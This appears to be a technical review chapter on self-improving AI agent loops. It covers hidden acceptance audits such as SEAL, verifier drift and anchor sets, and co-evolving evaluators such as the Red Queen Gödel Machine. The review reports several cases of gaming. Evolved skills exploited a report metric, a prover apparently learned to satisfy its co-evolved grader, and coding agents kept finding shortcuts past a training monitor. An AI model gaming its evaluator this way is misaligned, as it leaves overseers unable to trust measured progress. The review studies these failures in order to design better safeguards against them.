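The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is called SEAL, for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent keeps its own tests, but a separate audit decides whether to accept each change. The audit plays the game with the incumbent and the candidate on hidden cases, which are also separate from the final evaluation. It accepts the candidate if

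c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|)

where b is the incumbent's audit score, c is the candidate's, and δ_min and ρ set how large a loss the audit tolerates. Suppose ρ is 10%, δ_min is 0.5 and the incumbent scores 12. The audit then accepts any candidate that scores at least 10.8. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change. After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

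The tolerance keeps the audit from rejecting equally good candidates because of noise, but small losses can add up. Ten accepted losses of 10% each would leave about 35% of the original score. A builder can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the best version accepted so far.

A gate can instead require a minimum gain, γ, from each change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses a rule that does this and also checks tasks the agent could already do. If its error bounds hold, every accepted change raises the score by at least γ, so a system scored from 0 to 1 can accept at most 1/γ changes.

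### The Breakout experiments

Guo and colleagues compared SEAL with other rules in Breakout. The table gives the final program's hidden score, averaged over three runs. Random play scores 1.7 and a human scores 30.5.

| Model | No gate | Tests may only get stricter | Must beat a trivial program | Self-test gate with rollback | SEAL | SEAL with scores revealed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
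| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

The two rules that only constrained the agent's tests did worse than having no gate for four of the six models. An agent can make its tests stricter and still test the wrong situations, and a program can beat a trivial opponent while playing worse than the incumbent.

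The last column shows the effect of telling the agent its audit scores. On average, SEAL scored 21.5 with the scores hidden and 15.4 with them revealed, compared with 9.1 for no gate. Hiding the scores seems to help, but more than half of the difference comes from Doubao, which fell from 35.1 to 12.7 when they were revealed. Doubao's best and worst SEAL runs were 52 points apart. Without Doubao, the average difference is about 3 points. Even with its scores revealed, the outside audit did better than no gate for five of the six models.

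These runs did not all use the same number of proposals, so some of SEAL's lead could come from extra search. A smaller experiment gave every rule the same number:

| Model | No gate | Self-test gate with rollback | SEAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Average | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

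The search reached similar peak scores under all three rules. On average, the final program scored 6.9 points below the peak without a gate, 0.5 below with the self-test gate, and 0.4 below with SEAL. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from keeping good programs rather than finding better ones.

### How far the evidence supports an outside audit

Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using outside evidence:

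α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

Here α is the chance that a gate rejects a candidate that is no worse than the incumbent, and β is the chance that it accepts one that is worse. P₊ and P₋ describe the evidence the agent would see in those two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different P₊ and P₋ are, from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable. If good and bad changes look alike to the agent, no gate that relies on what the agent sees can make both kinds of error rare. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more.

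The inequality doesn't show that self-written tests are always uninformative, or that SEAL is the only or the smallest remedy. It also doesn't determine how large TV is in practice. The same limit applies to an outside audit, which helps only if its evidence separates good changes from bad ones better than the self-written tests do.

The matched experiment suggests that the agents' own tests provided useful information. The self-test gate with rollback raised the average score by 6.2 points, and SEAL added another 1.5, so the gate achieved about four-fifths of SEAL's gain without any outside audit. For DeepSeek, the self-test gate did slightly better than SEAL.

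Even the 1.5 points are uncertain. The experiment covered only four models and one game. Guo and colleagues call it a pilot and don't report the spread between runs. Results for the same rule also varied a lot between the two experiments. With the self-test gate, GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in the first and 19.9 in the second, while MiniMax scored 12.8 and then 1.6.

Results from three other games are encouraging but noisy. SEAL improved the average score in 9 of 12 comparisons, tied in 2 and did slightly worse in 1. Some of the improvements were much smaller than the variation between runs. On Ms. Pac-Man, for example, GPT-5.5's average rose from 779 to 801 points, while its runs differed by hundreds.

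The audit can also be wrong. In a longer DeepSeek run, it accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the hidden score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, so the run ended with a hidden score of 13.8. Some of the drop may be noise, since each hidden score averages only 30 episodes.

An outside audit is therefore a sensible safeguard, especially where the agent's tests might share its mistakes. Guo and colleagues claim that some outside boundary is necessary, but their experiments don't show that. A builder without a trustworthy audit can still get much of the benefit by saving every accepted version and rolling back when the self-tests detect a loss.

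### A checklist for the gate

**What stays hidden**

- Keep the audit cases, answers, scores and tolerance where the agent can neither read nor edit them. An unpassable case among them can reveal a leak.
- Draw the failures that the agent learns from from a separate pool, as Hu and Tang did in their main study.
- Set aside another group of cases that no gate ever uses, to measure real progress.

**What the gate reports back**

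- Tell the agent only whether the gate accepted the change. If it needs more detail to debug, supply that from the separate pool.
- Log every decision, including rejections, because each one uses some of the error budget.
- Let people see the scores, but record it when they change the loop in response. That is feedback too.

**When to refresh the held-out set**

- Replace it at once if the agent has seen any of the cases or answers.
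- Compare the gain on the gate's cases with the gain on the untouched ones at set intervals, and replace the gate's cases if the gap is larger than chance would explain. In Hu and Tang's loops, scoring the first and latest versions on 64 untouched cases cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred cases.
- Decide in advance how many acceptances one set may support, and replace it when the loop reaches that number even if nothing looks wrong.
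- Move the old cases to the debugging pool and score the incumbent on the new ones before judging another candidate. Its old score may include luck that the next candidate should not have to beat.

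## Replacing the verifier as the system improves

Fresh test cases don't help if the verifier itself has changed. Verifier drift is a change over time in what a verifier's score means, and it can make a system seem to improve or get worse when it has done neither. The usual check is to rescore an anchor set, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels, but some kinds of drift don't change the anchor scores.

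| Cause of drift | Logged scores | Anchor set | First repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge's model or prompt changes | A sudden step up or down on one date | The same items get different scores from that date | Restore the old judge, or re-score old outputs with the new one |
| Outputs move outside what the builder tested | A steady rise that people's ratings do not match | No change | Label a sample of recent outputs |
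| Scores saturate | Nearly every candidate ties near the top | Bad items still score lower than good ones | Use a more demanding verifier |
| The verifier trains alongside the system | Shifts whenever the verifier updates, often upwards | Agreement with the labels varies between versions | Freeze the verifier between checks |

Suppose a judge's average score for customer letters climbs from 7.0 to 7.6 in a week. The operators have it score 200 old letters again. If those also gain about 0.6, the judge has changed. If they don't, people need to rate some of the new letters. The letters have improved if these ratings are higher too. Otherwise, the system has found a feature that the judge overrates. Rescoring the old letters can't detect this because they don't have that feature.

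### A changed judge or a changed system

Companies often monitor a product with a judge rented from another company, which may update the model without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell whether a change in scores comes from the product or the judge. People label a set of anchor items before monitoring begins. At regular intervals between the product's outputs, the current judge re-scores a randomly chosen anchor item. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge.

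Li runs a betting test, like the one in PACE, on the product's scores and another on the anchor gaps. The monitor blames the judge if

anchor alarm ≤ product alarm + W

where each alarm is the number of outputs seen when it sounds, and W is a waiting period. If only the product alarm sounds, or the anchor alarm comes too late, the monitor blames the product. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge lowers the product's scores too, and may trigger that alarm first.

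In one test, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchor items and a re-score every five outputs, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 outputs. With 50 items and a re-score every 20 outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of output.

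The other test kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt. With a waiting period of 300 outputs, the monitor correctly identified the judge as a problem in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. Half of these runs also contained a real drop in quality. Li's rule isn't designed to identify both problems at once, so the operators would have to look for that drop after correcting the judge.

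A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every observation. On the chatbot data, that method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing changed, compared with 3% for the betting test.

Li's product alarm sounds only when scores fall, which suits a company worried about its product getting worse. In an improvement loop, a more lenient judge is the greater danger because it looks like progress. The loop can catch this by pausing before each round to score the whole anchor set. If a new judge raises scores by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across items, the average over 200 items has a standard error of only 0.014, so the shift is easy to detect.

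A new judge could give the same average score as the old one but rank candidates differently. The two Gemini judges gave identical scores to only 63% to 84% of items, depending on the quality they were scoring. The operators should therefore also check whether a new judge still puts pairs of anchor items in the right order.

*Elmes* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites both its data-generation prompt and its metric descriptions. The loop keeps a few question-and-answer pairs fixed after the first round and re-scores them with later metrics. A large change in their scores suggests that the standard has moved, but trusted human labels are needed to tell whether the new standard is better.

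### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

If a verifier will have to change anyway, the loop can schedule the changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that improves its evaluators along with the agents they score. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

The search keeps an archive of workspaces. Each contains an agent that does the task, such as writing papers, an evaluator, such as a paper reviewer, and a meta-agent that edits the code of all three to create new workspaces. The search then works as follows:

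1. **Freeze the evaluator.** One evaluator scores every task agent until the next checkpoint, so their scores are comparable.
2. **Let challengers compete.** Meanwhile, the search scores edited evaluators on an anchor set. Paper reviewers have to predict conference decisions, proof graders have to match human grades, and code reviewers have to recognise good and bad patches.
3. **Promote the best by a cautious lower bound.** At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the highest bound takes over. The current one wins ties.
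4. **Erase the scores that depended on the old evaluator.** Test results and anchor scores stay, as do the papers and programs themselves.
5. **Wait longer before the next checkpoint.** Each one comes after twice as many evaluations as the last.

The lower bound is

bound = 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

where S and F are the numbers of anchor cases that the evaluator judged rightly and wrongly. The Beta distribution describes which accuracies are plausible given those results. A challenger that gets five out of five right has a bound of about 0.61. A current evaluator that got 80 out of 100 right has a bound of about 0.73, so it stays. A challenger with 90 out of 100 has a bound of about 0.84 and would replace it.

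The bound keeps out challengers with too little evidence, but it does not test whether a challenger is better. A challenger that got 82 out of 100 right would also replace the evaluator that got 80, although luck could easily produce that difference. If every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor set, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the evaluator it replaces.

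Erasing old scores prevents the search from mixing two standards. In a control run that kept them, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings. With erasure, each new evaluator reordered the archive permanently, though the new order was not necessarily better.

### Why the checkpoints get further apart

Scores erased when the verifier is replaced have to be computed again. If every replacement meant re-scoring everything so far, a run with frequent replacements would spend most of its time re-scoring.

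The main runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations. With checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192 evaluations, the search would re-score at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 records

or 1.3 times the budget. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the maximum would be 100 + 200 + … + 12,200 = 750,300 records, or 61 times the budget. With one after every evaluation, it would be about 75 million.

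Doubling the budget adds one checkpoint to the doubling schedule and raises its maximum to 32,767, so the work also doubles. On the schedule with a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the work quadruples, to about 3 million. In general, if each checkpoint comes ρ times as late as the one before, a budget of B evaluations requires re-scoring at most

ρB / (ρ − 1)

records, or 2B when ρ is 2. The actual work is usually less, because the search re-scores an old agent only when it returns to it and can reuse the agent's stored output.

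The schedule also gives later evaluators, which should be better, more time to guide the search. But an evaluator that takes over at evaluation 8,192 stays for the last third of the run, so the agents have a long time to exploit any weakness it has.

### A better coder, with little help from the reviewers

Iacob and colleagues used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 demanding software tasks, to compare their search with a similar one that kept its evaluation fixed and used only the benchmark's tests. Their search added a code reviewer that evolved along with the coder. On 28 held-out tasks, their best coder passed 23 (82.1%) and the baseline's best passed 21 (75.0%). With so few tasks and only one run of each method, the difference could easily be luck.

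Even if the gain is real, the reviewers' verdicts probably did not cause it. The search found its best coder after three of the eleven replacements. Every reviewer before the final one accepted between 82% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. More likely, evolving a reviewer led the meta-agent to make useful changes to code that both roles shared. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected either this shared code or both roles.

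The final reviewer was much stricter. On patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for its predecessors. But it also accepted only 47% of the correct ones, down from 89%, so a loop that relied on this reviewer alone would discard more than half of its correct patches.

### Papers, proofs and a walking robot

The gain was larger for writing papers, where no test could score the output. Four AI reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. They accepted 21.8% of the papers from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer and 40.5% from the best writer evolved under changing reviewers. The best writer used five times as much search as the fixed-reviewer writer, but another writer evolved under changing reviewers reached 38.8% with about the same amount, so extra search explains little of the gain.

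One member of the panel had evolved in the same run as the winning writers, but acceptance still rises from about 26% to 44% without it. Individual panel members accepted anywhere from 5% to 86% of the same 100 papers by the best writer. No human experts read the papers, so the result shows that the writers learned to satisfy several AI reviewers but doesn't show that they learned to do better research.

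The results on olympiad proofs are mixed. Three AI graders scored proofs of 20 problems on a scale of 0 to 7. The best evolved prover had the highest mean score, 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system. But it earned full credit less often, 48.3% of the time compared with 55.0%. The standard errors are about 0.4 points and 6 percentage points, so neither gap is reliable.

The evolved prover also scored best with the grader that evolved alongside it. That grader gave full credit to 60% of the prover's proofs, while the other two gave it to 40% and 45%. All three gave full credit to 55% of the hand-built system's proofs. Without the co-evolved grader's scores, the evolved prover's mean drops to 4.03, just below the hand-built system's 4.08. The prover may have learned to produce what its own grader rewards.

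In another experiment, the evaluator's method stayed the same and the tasks became harder. Agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. After 20 evaluations, the search added an obstacle in the robot's path, and after 50 it added a wider one. Iacob and colleagues then asked the best agents to write rewards for a different task, jumping as high as possible. The robot's body reached an average peak height of 0.365 metres with this curriculum and 0.306 without it. All five searches with the curriculum produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it. Five runs per method is a small sample, but the experiment shows that a loop can make its verifier more demanding without training a judge.

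### Correcting leniency towards AI-written papers

Reviewers that evolved without any countermeasure accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × rejection rate for the collected AI papers

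This formula does not reward blanket rejection, since a reviewer that rejects everything scores only 0.5. The search selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of the evolved writers' papers.

The correction made the reviewer harsh on all papers and lowered its accuracy on human ones from 84% to 80%. The baseline's reviewer scored 88%. The conference had accepted half of the 100 test papers, so the published rates imply that the corrected reviewer accepted 31 of those 50 and one of the 50 that the conference had rejected.

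Equal acceptance rates also don't show that the reviewer treats the two groups fairly. To show that, we would need to know how good the AI-written papers were, and the method assumed that the old reviewer was wrong every time it accepted one. If some of the accepted papers were good, the new reviewer learned to reject good work. People could check by rating a sample of the collected papers before they become training targets.

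### Metrics assembled from small detectors

Anchor sets of 100 or more cases are expensive. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with only ten reference items. Their system builds a metric from small detectors that each check for one kind of fault. For customer letters, one detector might check for a missing date and another for a promise the company cannot keep. The system searches through combinations of detectors and favours those that agree with the reference items and with the consensus on unlabelled outputs. The researchers then check the result against a separate anchor set that the search never reads.

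The metric evolves together with an agent's written skills. On code generation, database queries and report writing, this approach produced 88% to 110% of the improvement that the same skill loop achieved with correct answers or the best available rubric. People can also read the metric's detectors and repair them one at a time, which is much harder with a single judge.

The agent's skills evolved to exploit the metric for reports. An independent judge detected this, and a change to one detector fixed it. Afterwards, a judge preferred the new reports to those from before the evolution in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference. When Zhang and colleagues removed the anchor checks, the metric stopped measuring quality.

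Ten items are enough to guide a search but too few to certify its result. A metric that judges all ten correctly could still have a true error rate of up to 26%, using the 95% confidence bound that is approximately 3/n for larger samples. The method therefore needs the hidden anchor and the independent judge.

### Learning to find flaws with the answer in view

Training a verifier on a harder version of its task can also improve it. A model that can't find the mistake in a plausible solution can often find it when given a correct solution to compare. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses this difference to train the verifier without human comments or a stronger model.

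The same model plays teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem, an attempt and a reference solution, while the student sees only the problem and the attempt. The student writes its own feedback, and training makes its choice of words more like the teacher's at each step:

student(feedback | problem, attempt) → teacher(feedback | problem, attempt, reference)

An extra reward encourages the student to accept correct attempts and reject wrong ones. Training the student to copy feedback the teacher had already written did not help. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student's own feedback soon strays from those examples, and the student has not learned how to continue from there.

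The verifier has no reference solution when it is in use. It comments on each attempt, and a generator revises the attempt for up to 20 rounds. Accuracy kept rising with a trained verifier. With an untrained one, the verifier's scores rose while accuracy stayed flat, a clear case of outputs shifting toward errors the verifier misses.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time. Training the verifier raised the final success rate on these problems from 20.6% to 27.4%. Of the problems that the model had not solved in any of 32 attempts, it solved 5.5% with a trained verifier, up to twice the rate with an untrained one. The gains were much larger in science, where the model answered 1.5% of the hardest questions correctly by itself, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with a trained one.

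Wu and Raghunathan then froze the verifier and trained the generator to use its comments, with correct answers as the reward. The generator's first attempts, made without a verifier, improved from 36.7% to 47.7% correct on the easier group of mathematics problems. Ordinary training for the same number of extra steps gave no gain. Most of this improvement did not depend on the better verifier. Across both groups of problems, a generator trained on its own feedback, without first being trained to give feedback, got 29.8% of first attempts right, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the improved verifier. The trained verifier helped more over 20 rounds of revision, raising the score from 39.4% with self-feedback to 43.3%.

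This method upgrades the verifier once and then keeps it fixed. In principle, the generator and verifier could keep improving in turn, since a better generator would produce harder mistakes for training the next verifier, but Wu and Raghunathan tried only one cycle. The method also needs a reference solution for every training problem. They leave open whether it works for code or open-ended tasks, where many good answers may differ from the reference.

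### Should the verifier move at all?

The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, so the verifier has to evolve with it. The team had to keep adding patterns to its monitor for coding agents during training because the agents kept finding new shortcuts. When Iacob and colleagues used the same paper reviewer for a whole run, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts no longer distinguished a better writer from a worse one.

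The opposing view is that a system that can change its own standard will eventually lower it. *DecoEvo*, which presents a method for evolving rubrics, warns that if new rubrics are chosen by the current system's score, the system can appear to improve only because the rubric became easier. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, therefore let their loop rewrite its training data, its weights and the software around the model, but not the evaluator that decides whether to release the result. SEAL's hidden audit of game-playing agents follows the same principle.

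Sealing the evaluator works only if a good one exists. Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops in 22 fields. In 53 of them, the field's work could be checked by running tests, by simulation or by reproducing a known result. Economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy had one loop among them, for the narrow task of classifying legal charges. A loop for improving legal arguments would have no reliable fixed evaluator to seal, and a fixed language-model judge could be exploited in the way the Qwen Team describes.

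The two camps differ less than they seem to, because the Red Queen Gödel Machine also keeps one part fixed. The evaluator that guides the search changes, but every challenger must qualify on the same anchor set. Iacob and colleagues say that this ground truth must remain, whatever other objectives a builder adds. Zhang and colleagues' metric collapsed without its anchor checks, which supports this claim.

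*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* trains a rubric writer alongside the model without human labels, using a small frozen judge and pairs of the model's own answers. The rubric writer earns a reward when its criteria lead the judge to rank a pair correctly. Freezing the judge removes one source of drift, but the rubrics can still change what the scores mean. A builder who copies this design should therefore check the rubrics against human labels from outside the loop.

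There is less evidence that updating the evaluator leads to better final results than keeping it fixed. In an experiment on proofs, Iacob and colleagues compared their full method with a search whose evaluator stayed fixed while the code for proving and grading evolved. The full method's prover scored 3.60 out of 7 (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67), and the fixed-evaluator search's prover scored 3.05 (2.11 to 4.04). Their graders agreed with human grades 67.3% and 65.7% of the time, respectively. Both differences favour the full method but are small compared with the uncertainty.

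A fixed final check is the safer default, since even a loop whose evaluator changes needs one to decide which changes to accept. It makes sense to replace the evaluator that guides the search once its scores no longer distinguish between candidates, provided the new one does better on cases the loop did not choose.

### When the anchor runs out

An anchor set prevents drift by holding every new evaluator to the same labels, but this also limits what the evaluators can learn. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor set lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one, which keeps them accurate, restricts them to its own distinction between good and bad. For example, conference decisions are an imperfect measure of a paper's quality, so a reviewer that predicts them perfectly also reproduces the committee's mistakes.

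An anchor set limits how many times the evaluator can be replaced. Suppose the set has 100 equally weighted cases and the search measures accuracy on it exactly. Each replacement must get at least one more case right than the last evaluator, so there can be at most 100 replacements. Once an evaluator gets every case right, the anchor can't show further improvement. In practice, the anchor becomes uninformative much earlier, when the remaining errors are mostly caused by wrong labels in the anchor itself.

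Iacob and colleagues suggest adding other objectives and keeping the anchor as a guardrail. Their first attempt was a penalty for accepting AI-written papers. The collection of AI papers changes at each replacement, so a reviewer can improve on the current objective while getting worse at predicting conference decisions, as theirs did.

People can also extend the anchor with newly labelled cases. Li recommends refreshing it periodically because human standards can change too, and the old labels may no longer reflect what the operators want. New cases can come from real use. The Qwen Team collected more than 535,000 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant and had a language model classify the engineers' reactions. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the reactions were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Such a collection would supply many failures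 but few confirmed successes, and people would still have to check the labels before adding any cases to an anchor set.

Operators who change the anchor or the judge should score some old versions of the system under both standards. Suppose the old judge gave version A 6.0 and version B 6.8, and a stricter new judge gives them 5.1 and 5.6. Both judges prefer B, so the earlier progress was probably real. If version C then gets 5.9 from the new judge, it has gained 0.3 over B. Comparing that 5.9 with B's old 6.8 would make the improvement look like a loss of 0.9.
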